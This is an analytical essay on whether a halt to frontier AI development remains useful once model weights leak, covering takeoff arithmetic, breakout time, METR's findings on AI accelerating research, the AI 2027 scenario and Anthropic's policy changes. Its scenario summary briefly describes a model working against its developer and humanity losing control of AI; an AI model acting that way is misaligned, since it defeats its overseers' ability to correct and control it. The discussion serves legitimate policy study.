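*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) divides the feedback loop into two steps. AI systems add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, which add to it again. Developers can use better software for research almost at once, whereas better chips take years to design and manufacture. The paper therefore focuses on a takeoff driven by software alone, with a fixed stock of chips.

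OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if AI models were as good as experts and cost no more to run than today's. Chan and colleagues estimate that the company has enough inference compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On one set of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in a run of up to a working day, and dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million. By the same arithmetic, the 16 H200 chips that ran Kimi K3 at 147 tokens a second would do the work of about 25 people.

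To see how progress might speed up, the paper supposes that AI does all the research and that the workforce grows in proportion to the quality of the software, A. Then:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

λ measures how much extra research effort adds to progress, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows if it is smaller. Estimates from three areas of AI research average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. At those values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start.

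It matters which model leaks, because on the same figures the first three doublings take 10.5 months and the other six take only 6.6 months in total. Someone who steals the model after the third doubling skips more than 60% of the time, even though that is only a third of the doublings.

A holder with fewer chips takes longer at every stage. One that starts at a tenth of the leader's pace would need 14 years to complete all nine doublings, or five and a half years if it starts from the model stolen after the third doubling. These figures are examples, not forecasts, because people still do much of the research and the calculation leaves out shortages of compute and data.

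### A halt designed around breakout time

In September 2026, shortly before a summit between Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, a proposal for an AI pause suggested judging the rules by "breakout time". It defined this as the time a skilled, well-resourced team would need to get from its best available model to a gravely dangerous one, meaning a model that can improve itself without human help or can enable a biological attack on people.

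The idea comes from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year from having enough material for a bomb. If Iran had broken the deal, other governments would have had that year to notice and respond. A halt on AI could similarly allow models that were not dangerous in themselves, provided that making them dangerous would take long enough for governments to catch anyone who tried.

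The proposal aims for a breakout time of two to three years, mainly because estimates of that time could be badly wrong. If governments aimed for three years and the actual time was one, they would still have time to act. If they aimed for one year and were wrong by the same factor, they would have four months.

Governments would also adjust the limits. If someone published a model stronger than the rules allowed, governments would reduce the number of chips any one organisation could hold. If a more efficient training method leaked, they could lower the permitted capability. A weaker model with more chips might leave the same breakout time as a stronger model with fewer.

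The target is already hard to meet. According to the proposal, AI is only one to two years from fully automating its own improvement, so freezing today's frontier would leave too little time unless chip limits were very strict. The proposal therefore calls for developers to delete their strongest models, but that could take everyone back only as far as the best published model.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

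An AI model can help to build its successor, whereas a stock of uranium does not speed up the centrifuges that enrich it. The contrast is less complete than the proposal suggests, because most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium goes into the first few per cent of enrichment. A country with a large stock of reactor fuel has already done much of that work, which is partly why the deal capped both the size and the enrichment level of Iran's stock.

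A bigger difference is that Iran could give up its uranium, while the holder of a leaked model could hand over one copy and keep another. Iran shipped most of its enriched stock to Russia, and inspectors could weigh what remained.

Engineers also know roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much more progress would make a given model dangerous, so any breakout time for AI depends on a forecast. The deal covered one country with known facilities, while leaked weights could have many holders, each with a different breakout time. Governments would have to plan for the fastest holder outside their control, perhaps without knowing who it was.

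Chips are in some ways easier to control than centrifuges, because making the most advanced ones requires ASML's machines. But a great many chips already exist, and nobody monitors most of them.

### What breakout time depends on

Breakout time works like the catch-up times given earlier, except that the finishing line is a dangerous capability instead of the leaders' best model:

breakout time = remaining distance ÷ pace

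One way to measure the distance is in months of work by a leading developer without AI help. The holder's pace, compared with that developer's, then depends on its chips and on how much its best model speeds up research:

pace = (share of the leader's chips)ᵃ × research speed-up

The exponent a sets how much a shortage of chips slows the work. Suppose a holder has 1% of the leader's chips, no help from AI, and work left that would take the leader three months. If a is one half, pace is proportional to the square root of compute, so the holder moves at a tenth of the leader's pace and needs 30 months.

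The table gives the breakout time in months for other invented cases.

| Exponent | 1% of the chips, no speed-up | 1% of the chips, threefold speed-up | 10% of the chips, no speed-up | 10% of the chips, threefold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 9.5 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| ½ | 30 | 10 | 9.5 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 300 | 100 | 30 | 10 |

The exponent matters more than anything else in the table. With 1% of the chips and no speed-up, raising it from a quarter to one lengthens the time from less than a year to 25 years. Arguments about whether a small holder could break out therefore depend largely on the exponent they assume, even when they don't mention it.

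*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the square root some support. It uses a simple model in which research labour and computing for experiments matter equally. In that model, a holder with as many good researchers as the leader but 1% of its chips would move at a tenth of the leader's pace. But a holder that relies on AI systems as its researchers has to run them on chips too. If the leader had also automated its research, the holder would have 1% of the labour as well as 1% of the experiments, and in the same model it would move at 1% of the leader's pace. Automation could therefore make both much faster while widening the gap between them.

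The formula also implies that chip limits would have to fall sharply after a leak. If a newly published model halved the remaining distance, pace would have to halve to keep breakout time the same. Because pace grows with the square root of chip holdings, holdings would have to fall to a quarter of their previous level. If the model also doubled the speed of research, they would have to fall to a sixteenth. Governments would struggle to make a cut that deep quickly, and it would affect only the chips they had found.

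### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The best evidence on the speed-up comes from inside Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their finding that, since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast as over the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

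METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably mattered in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fits that view. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A new kind of model can speed up progress even if AI does none of the research.

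The figure depends on the method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. If it could, the redacted material would be worth stealing along with the weights.

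Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reasons that progress comes from more training compute as well as better methods, and that better methods depend on more than researchers. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra concludes that AI may have to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast to double overall progress, though the number is very uncertain. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold.

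A thief would not get all of that from the weights alone. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. The model therefore can't yet replace first-rate researchers for a holder who has none, although researchers at Anthropic described signs that this might soon change.

OpenAI's figures show the models' strengths and weaknesses. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents had a 79% success rate in monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex tasks in writing the code that runs models. That weakness would hurt a thief who had to write such code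 for a stolen closed model. The thief could settle for slower code than OpenAI needs, but would then get less work out of each chip.

The help is also expensive. Udinmwen puts the cost of one researcher's use of coding agents at up to $23,000 a day. At that rate, a criminal group with a million dollars could pay for one researcher's agents for about six weeks.

### Getting more from each experiment

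A holder with few chips gains the most from a model that uses them efficiently. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models choose experiments. Each model worked on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data to train a language model on. The model proposed an experiment, a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran it on a single H100, and the model used the result to decide what to try next. It had 40 hours of computing for each attempt. Twenty-four human experts, at least two for each problem, worked under the same limits.

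The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it could reach the same score on the same chip in less than half the time. That differs from doing the work with half the chips, because a researcher with more time can learn from one result before planning the next experiment. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that.

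The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 final solutions from the models for new ideas. Many combined or adapted published methods, but none contained a component missing from the literature. Neither did the experts' solutions, so the test may not require much invention.

Real research is also messier. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, efficiency fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from random variation between runs.

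The experiments are small enough for a small holder of leaked weights to run, since a 16-chip cluster could run sixteen of them at once. The model would help the holder get more from the cluster and rediscover or combine known methods, but it is much less clear whether it could take research beyond the frontier. The original developer could use the same model with far more chips, so an efficient model shortens breakout time without closing the gap between the holder and the developer.

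### Could a shortage of chips prevent a takeoff?

Much of the case for a takeoff on existing chips comes from the research group Forethought. In a 2025 Forethought paper, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth examined whether automated research could keep accelerating through better software alone. Both also contributed to Chan and colleagues' paper, which uses a similar measure, r = λ ÷ β. If r is above 1, automated research speeds up faster than new ideas become harder to find. Central estimates of r for three areas of AI research fall between 1.2 and 1.9.

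The evidence behind those estimates is weak. For two of the three areas, the range of plausible values for r includes values below 1, in which case progress would fade. The estimates also come from years when developers were adding chips rapidly. Some of the progress credited to better ideas may have depended on having more chips to test them on, in which case r would be lower if the number of chips were fixed.

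*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how easily research labour can replace computing power. In the basic model the two are strong substitutes, so a laboratory with plenty of AI researchers could make rapid progress without more chips. But when the model allows for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, more researchers without more chips would add almost nothing. Whitfill and Wu say that their data are limited.

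The two answers differ because nobody knows how large the important experiments have to be. If small tests reliably predict what will work in a large model, researchers can make progress with a few chips. Developers already predict some results this way, and Chan and colleagues suggest that AI researchers might get better at it or find improvements that need no experiments. More efficient training doesn't solve the problem by itself, because although each test takes less compute, developers can also train more powerful models with the same chips, and those models may need larger tests.

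Long training runs are another obstacle, since they can take three months or more even at a leading company. A run that filled a leader's data centre for three months would take 25 years on 1% of the chips, so a small holder would have to rely on post-training or far more efficient methods.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate how close AI progress is to accelerating without more human researchers or training compute. It calculates that for this to happen, each extra point on the Epoch AI capability index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, it estimates that the actual gain has been around 9% per point, although it has been rising.

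Jaffe and Sherburn add the gain from better-chosen experiments, which that estimate leaves out. With this gain included, progress could sustain itself across most of the range of values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, provided AI directed every experiment and companies spent nothing on human researchers. If a third of spending still went to people, progress could sustain itself only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. On these figures, a self-sustaining takeoff needs almost complete automation, which no developer has reached.

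METR may have seen better evidence. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. But the blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so other researchers cannot use it to settle the dispute. The finding also concerns a company whose chip supply keeps growing, which may not be true of a rival under export controls or a treaty.

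A criminal group or a small firm can't run large experiments or many AI researchers, so it matters little to them whether one can replace the other. It matters much more for a state that already has tens of thousands of chips. If large experiments are essential, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model, stopping that state from getting more chips would hold back its research even with a stolen model. If AI researchers can replace those experiments, as in their first model, the chips it already has might be enough.

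### The stolen model in AI 2027

The best-known story about the theft of model weights is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, trains a model called Agent-2, which triples the speed at which the company finds better training methods. In early 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights for DeepCent, the fictional company leading China's AI effort. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, but they do little damage because China has moved much of its computing power to an isolated site.

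In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent's group of companies controls about half of that. The first assumption is close to China's real share of about 10%, but the second is much bolder. Chinese developers such as Moonshot still compete with one another for scarce chips, and China is not publicly known to have pooled half its supply behind one project.

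Pooling chips would make the thief much faster. AI 2027 projected that a leading company would hold roughly 15–20% of the world's computing power by late 2027. With 6%, DeepCent would have about a third as much, and by the square-root rule it would move at 58% of OpenBrain's pace. A Chinese company with only 1% would move at about 24%. A theft would therefore be far more dangerous if the government was ready to take chips from other companies and give them to the thief.

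Agent-2 now looks plausible. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of overall progress, as Anthropic appears to have done, means finding better training methods two to three times as fast. Agent-2 gives OpenBrain a similar speedup, and Mowshowitz puts the real acceleration several months ahead of the scenario. Anthropic may already have models that would be nearly as useful to a thief as Agent-2, if the thief could also supply the necessary researchers and chips.

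By the autumn of 2027 in the scenario, DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain, which has just discovered signs that its newest model is working against it. A committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to slow down. In one ending the committee votes to continue and humanity eventually loses control of AI, while in the other it votes to slow down and OpenBrain replaces the model with safer ones. The committee's major concern is that China could take the lead, and a real government considering a halt would be just as concerned.

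### Who gets there first if the leaders stop

A halt by the leaders could let someone less careful reach a takeoff first, but it might also prevent the models needed for that takeoff from ever being built. The nine-doubling example shows both effects. Suppose the ninth doubling produces a dangerous model and a rival works at 58% of the leader's pace, like DeepCent with its pooled chips. The table counts months from today.

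| What happens | Leader reaches the dangerous model | Rival reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Leader continues and the rival steals its model after three doublings | 17 | 22 |
| Leader halts today and the rival steals its current model at once | Not during the halt | 30 |
| Leader halts today, with no theft and the rival one doubling behind | Not during the halt | 40 |

The dates are far too early to be forecasts, since they assume that both sides have already automated all their research and have enough chips and data for it. The differences between the rows are more useful. In this example, halting delays the first dangerous model by 23 months without a theft and by 13 months with one. The rival also builds a dangerous model eight months later than if the leader had continued, because it has only today's model to steal.

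But after a halt, the rival is the first to build the dangerous model. If the leader could have kept that model under control and the rival could not, the halt would have delayed its arrival from 17 months to 30 but made it unsafe. This worry is part of Amodei's objection to a pause.

A leader that carries on doesn't keep the model from the rival for long, however, because in the example it is only five months ahead. Those months might be enough if AI was by then advancing ten times as fast as at the start, since they would bring roughly four years of progress at the old pace. The leader might use such an advantage to disable the rival's data centres. Chan and colleagues warn that a state that expected this might attack first.

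An early lead is also much less useful if the leader can't control what it builds. Chan and colleagues regard reliable oversight of AI by other AI as an unsolved problem, and a careful company that lost control of its model might do as much harm as a careless one. In that case, the 13 months would be more valuable than building the model first. They would be most useful if governments spent them negotiating with the rival or limiting its access to chips, and would achieve very little if the leaders only waited.

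The benefit depends on stopping before the more useful models exist. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. A halt that stopped companies from releasing such models, but let them keep training them for internal use, would leave thieves with better weights to steal every few months.

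## Whether the window for a useful halt closes when weights spread

People who write about AI policy disagree about whether a halt would still be worthwhile once somebody outside it has the weights of a capable model. Some think it would be too late, while others think so only if the leaked model is itself dangerous. Some think each leak reduces the time a halt can gain but doesn't eliminate it. Others think careful developers would gain nothing by stopping while their rivals carried on, whether or not weights had leaked.

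### Too late already

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and Council on Foreign Relations fellow, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that "follower labs" could build automated hacking systems on open-weight models. He warned that once someone has such a model, "no one is able to prevent them from using it". The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* quotes this warning and concludes that people who want a pause are "already too late". It says that Chinese hackers have already used such a system against Taiwanese government websites.

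Mallaby instead wants an equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for AI. According to The Wire China, he thinks American controls on chip exports have failed, so the United States and China need to agree on AI safety. He accepts that nobody can stop people from using a model they already have, but he wants governments to keep more such models from spreading.

The Free Beacon replies that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not work, because there were five recognised nuclear states when it came into force and four more countries have acquired the bomb since. But four more in over fifty years is a failure only if the treaty was meant to prevent any spread at all. Most people who want a halt on AI would be delighted if only four more states acquired dangerous models in that time. However, the comparison understates how hard it is to stop AI models from spreading, because each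 state has to build its own bombs, whereas anyone with the weights can copy them.

The Free Beacon's argument about defence is stronger. Governments already face constant cyberattacks, so it argues that no sane leader would give up advanced security tools and hope that others would punish the attackers. Most proposed halts would let defenders keep using existing models. But defenders who obeyed a limit on post-training could do little to improve those models, while someone with a leaked copy could keep tuning it for attacks. A long halt could therefore make some attacks harder to stop.

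The attack on Taiwan shows that it is too late to keep AI hacking tools away from hackers. A halt on development is meant to keep them from getting much better tools, and the attack doesn't show that it is too late for that.

### It depends on which model has spread

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* aims to stop AI progress before anyone builds a system that could automate AI research. When Scher and colleagues published it in November 2025, dozens of models already exceeded its training limit, and anyone could download some of them. They still believed the plan would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it at once. By this reasoning, a model's spread closes the window only if the model can cause a catastrophe or do the research needed to build one that can.

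Scher and colleagues don't expect the opportunity for a useful halt to last. They warn that monitoring could become unworkable if AI increasingly speeds up AI research, if chips become more widely available, or if new suppliers of chip-making equipment emerge. Each becomes more likely the longer governments wait. The forecasts they cite for automated AI research have median dates from 2028 to 2033. Those dates now look late, since the September 2026 proposal based on breakout time estimates that AI's improvement of itself will be fully automated in one to two years.

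This answer is useful only if somebody can tell whether a model is dangerous, and so far developers have found that difficult. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in its tests for biological weapons. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials finish.

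Testing whether a model can automate research is no easier. In February 2026, Anthropic said on its policy page (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do everything an entry-level researcher at the company does, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. The company has since adopted a higher threshold, at which a model could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. That figure isn't directly comparable with the threshold, because METR used a later baseline and AI accounts for only part of the speed-up.

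So the second answer is probably right in principle but hard to act on. A government that planned to halt just before a dangerous model could spread might find out only afterwards that it had waited too long.

### Less time, but still some

A halt can also prevent later leaks from being worse than the first. Suppose a foreign state steals the best model today, and a criminal group breaks into the same company two years from now. If development stops after the first theft, the criminals get the model the state already has instead of one with two more years of progress. Since no frontier developer can yet keep a determined state from stealing its weights, this protection could be valuable even after a theft.

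Lifland makes a similar judgement about time. He would pause at once and negotiate with China, and if the talks failed, he would also look for ways to slow China down. A theft would leave less time for this, but that time would still have some value. In the earlier takeoff example, a halt delayed the first dangerous model by 23 months without a theft and by 13 months with one.

Whether 13 months is enough depends on what people need the time for. A company could make its weights much harder to steal in that time, and governments might negotiate an agreement. But Scher and colleagues think it could take decades to learn how to build superintelligence safely. On that estimate, a halt that gains 13 months is useful mainly if it leads to a longer one. The time lost to a leak also depends on what the model can do. The theft of an ordinary chatbot might not shorten the available time at all, while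 the theft of a model that can replace researchers might eliminate nearly all of it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, promises a delay in development and release if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic could argue strongly that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed that it had a significant lead. A leak could therefore cancel the promise by giving competitors such a model.

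Anthropic's promise to delay could lapse the day it discovered that a capable rival had stolen the model. If the theft went undetected, Anthropic would keep delaying in the false belief that it was ahead. The promise makes sense as a way to use a lead, but it depends on the company knowing who has its weights.

### A halt by the careful alone

Amodei has long argued that a halt by careful developers would fail even if nobody stole model weights. In January 2026 he called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, untenable. If one company stopped, he wrote, others would build the technology nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would continue. He saw no way to persuade or force those states to stop. He preferred to deny them chips, which might give the democracies a few years' lead to develop AI more carefully.

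By November, Amodei had become more willing to slow down. He still rejected a pause, but he wrote that AI was now in the most treacherous part of its development and that developers needed to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He proposed laws that included speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. In December, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that Amodei would support a pause on frontier development if it was global, verifiable and included China. His objection to a halt that excludes China is therefore not an argument against an agreement that China joins.

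Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. But he thinks Amodei merely asserts that careful work can make the risks very small. If it can't, developing advanced AI before China does is worth much less.

Amodei's preferred strategy also depends on keeping weights secure. A lead built on chip controls helps only while the rival lacks the leading model. If the rival can steal each new model, the leader's progress speeds the rival up, by eight months in the earlier takeoff example.

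### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, Anthropic said it would unilaterally "commit to pause" the scaling of its models, delay their release, or both, if its safety measures could not keep up. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced this policy with one that has no such requirement. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

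Anthropic calls pausing a collective action problem. If one developer paused for safety while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old version would probably have required the company to protect its weights against state-backed hackers once its models reached certain capabilities. The company's leaders thought that might happen within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. Staff also faced pressure to conclude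 that a model was not dangerous, because finding otherwise could have stopped the company's work.

Karnofsky doesn't think developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has a reason to carry on even though all would be better off if they all stopped. He believes some companies close behind the frontier would welcome a rival's pause as an opportunity. If so, a rival's offer to stop would not persuade them to stop too. He allows that Anthropic might someday do best to pause alone to raise the alarm, but he doesn't want it to promise this in advance.

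Critics object more to the broken promise than to the reasoning. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that people relied on the pledge and that abandoning it will make later agreements between companies and governments harder. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying Anthropic employees told him they were ready to pause if they could not withstand state-backed hackers. Habryka agrees that the old policy was unworkable but thinks Anthropic should stop scaling its models and campaign for a pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, never believed in the pledge and says events have proved him right.

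Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, are more sympathetic. They point out that the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor moved ahead without equivalent ones, and they doubt the company would have paused. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not keep. But they think a pause would have been a more credible warning than a published report, and that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation.

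The most important change for a halt is in security. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic now lists protection against theft by states only among its recommendations for the whole industry. The company can therefore keep training more capable models that it knows a determined state could steal. Anthropic argues that if it stopped, less careful developers would set the pace, but those developers' governments may be among the thieves. Its case would be stronger if it showed that the safety research it can do by staying at the frontier is worth more than what a thief would gain from its newer models.

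Anthropic has not entirely given up on pausing. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, and in November it unilaterally postponed a training run. In June it wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of a temporary pause. A blogger who quotes that statement in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) finds it rather convenient for Anthropic, because a company with billions of dollars in revenue would keep earning during a pause while its competitors stood still.

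### Slowing the frontier by publishing everything

Jake Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, wants to slow frontier AI development by spreading weights deliberately. In September 2026, he wrote *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026), asking Amodei to support a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. The law would exempt models used only inside a company.

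Gold argues that the leading companies would shape any other law meant to slow them down, because nobody else understands the technology well enough to write it. The rules would grow more complicated with every incident. Only large companies could afford the lawyers, so the law would protect the companies it was meant to restrain.

The letter doesn't explain how publishing weights would slow development, but presumably it would make models less profitable. Suppose a company spends $2 billion on developing a model and charges customers twice what it costs to run. It needs $4 billion in sales to recover its investment. If it has to publish the weights, other firms can sell the same model, and competition might push the price down to 10% above the running cost. The company would then need $22 billion in sales. Investors would be less willing to pay for the next model, so the frontier would advance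 more slowly.

Publishing a model's weights evidently doesn't stop development, although it might discourage the most expensive projects. Moonshot publishes its best models, and one cloud company had Kimi K3 running the day after its release, so other firms could compete quickly. Moonshot still brought out a better model 99 days later.

The proposal looks worse when the danger is a rival's breakout. Suppose an American company is 24 months from a dangerous model and a rival working at the same speed is seven months behind, so it needs 31. Gold's law halves the American company's speed, so that company now needs 48 months. But the rival can download the American model and start from the same point. If the rival's speed doesn't change, it reaches the dangerous model in 24 months, before the American company and as soon as anyone would have without the law.

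If the law also halves the rival's speed, neither reaches the goal for 48 months. That could happen if the rival is a company, because free American models would reduce its sales too, even in a country where the law didn't apply. A state that funded its laboratories with taxes would be much less affected. Gold's plan might therefore slow a commercial race, but it would help a determined government.

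Gold says there is "nothing in it to game or dodge", but the exemption for internal models is an obvious loophole. A company could keep its best model to itself, use it for AI research, and sell the software or drug designs the model produced. That kind of private use might also lead to a takeoff. If a published model proved dangerous, nobody could withdraw it.

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, wants more American open-weight models for the opposite reason. He thinks the country whose models everyone else builds on could win the AI race, and that Amodei's plan would let China become that country. Users downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months. Leavy and Gold could both be right, because compulsory publication might make American models more widely used while leaving American companies with less money to improve them.

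### Nine cases

Much of the disagreement arises because people have different leaks in mind. In the table below, a model is above the danger level if it can cause catastrophic harm or do AI research without people. It is near that level if a skilled holder of the weights could get it there with more post-training or better tools. In every case shown, the leading developers have stopped and the holder of the weights has not.

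| Leaked model | Holder | What the halt still delays | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the danger level | Small group | Access to a much better model through a later leak | Fraud and ordinary hacking with this one |
| Below the danger level | Firm | Access to a better base for its products | Sale of specialised versions |
| Below the danger level | Large state | A dangerous successor, often by years if chip limits hold | Immediate catch-up with the frontier |
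| Near the danger level | Small group | Access to a model that is dangerous without further work | Serious attacks by skilled members |
| Near the danger level | Firm | Dangerous abilities that need large-scale training | Post-training that makes the model dangerous in one field |
| Near the danger level | Large state | A dangerous successor, perhaps by months | The state's own work to cross the line |
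| Above the danger level | Small group | Access to something worse | A catastrophe that takes only one copy |
| Above the danger level | Firm | Further leaks of stronger models | Catastrophic misuse, or resale to a state |
| Above the danger level | Large state | Very little, unless others can restrict its chips | Automated research in its own data centres |

A small group with leaked weights cannot build a successor model, so a halt mainly affects what it can get next. For a large state, which could build a successor, the halt affects how much of the work it has to do itself. A leak to a state therefore undermines the halt more as models get closer to automating research, while the danger from a small group depends more on whether a single copy can do terrible damage.

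Today's published models are probably below the danger level for AI research, since even the best closed models still need skilled people to do it. Some published models may be near the danger level for hacking, and it is unclear from tests whether any have reached it for biology. A single model can therefore belong in different rows for different dangers. A halt now could be too late to keep capable hacking models from criminals but early enough to delay automated AI research by years.

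### When diffusion happens

A dangerous ability can spread long after the weights do, but the table shows the leak as an event with a date. The hackers who attacked Taiwan used a system built on an open model. Publishing the weights made the attack possible, but people still had to turn the model into a hacking tool.

Further training can also affect whether a halt is still useful after weights spread. Moonshot turned Kimi K3 into the much stronger K3.1 Pro mostly through post-training. Someone who had taken a copy of K3 could have tried something similar, perhaps using methods that nobody had thought of when K3 came out. Old copies also become cheaper to run, so more people can use them.

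An earlier Anthropic policy, in effect from October 2024, called for a full reassessment of a model after six months of accumulated post-training improvements, even if the company had not greatly increased training compute. But a developer can reassess only the versions it knows about. Nobody is likely to retest a stolen copy after the thief has improved it, and testing every altered version of a published model is impossible.

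Even the original model's abilities may remain uncertain. More than nine months after Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards in May 2025, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that its models posed a high risk of helping people make weapons. If one of those models had leaked in the meantime, nobody could have said whether a dangerous ability had spread with it.

Suppose that a state steals a model's weights in January 2027. By June its engineers have trained the model to find software flaws that they could use to attack power stations, and by December a new method lets the model do much of the work of an AI researcher. The developer and other governments learn of the theft only in March 2028, 14 months after it happened, which is about how long the SolarWinds intruders went unnoticed.

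Governments would have to act before they knew most of this. *How powerful AIs get cheap* is fairly optimistic that American and Chinese officials could work together to keep dangerous AI from spreading, because the two governments kept up secret contacts even after the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. It is less optimistic that officials would see the danger soon enough. If they waited for proof that a dangerous model had spread, the thief in this example would have had a working AI researcher for three months before talks began.

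## Measures on security, release, withdrawal and defence

The argument that a leak defeats a halt has four premises, and a halt can survive a leak if any one of them is false. Nobody can recall copies of the weights, so the available measures are meant to keep copies from reaching anyone outside the halt, make them less harmful, or slow down a holder who wants to build something more dangerous. Most of these measures must be taken by a certain point, and several must be taken before the halt begins.

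| Measure | What it could prevent | When it has to be in place |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger security | Theft of a closed model | Before the halt, as far as possible |
| Testing before publication | Release of a dangerous model | Before each release |
| Filtering training data | Some kinds of misuse | Before training |
| Resistance to modification, or locks to particular chips | Retraining or running a copy | Before the weights get out |
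| Deleting the strongest closed models | Later theft or distillation of those models | Before anyone steals them |
| Software and biological defences | Serious harm from misuse | Before dangerous copies are common |
| Sanctions and threats of sabotage | Development of a more dangerous model | Before the holder has nearly finished |

### Security before a halt

Stopping a training run does not protect the models a company has already trained. The weights stay on its servers, and a thief can still exploit the same staff, suppliers and network connections. Suppose the chance of a successful theft is 5% a month. Over a one-year halt, the chance of at least one theft would be 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). If the company had cut the monthly chance to 1% before the halt, the one-year chance would be 11%. These percentages are invented to illustrate how much a halt depends on companies' earlier security work.

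Companies shouldn't put off a halt until that work is finished, because if they keep training in the meantime, a thief who breaks in gets a better model.

Barnett and colleagues compared five plans for halting or restricting dangerous AI work and found that most of them require protecting weights and limiting open release. In 2025 they saw no technical obstacle to limiting release but thought weight security still needed significant effort. Even RAND's highest security level would not stop every top-priority operation by a capable state, and security does not help with a model that somebody has already stolen or published.

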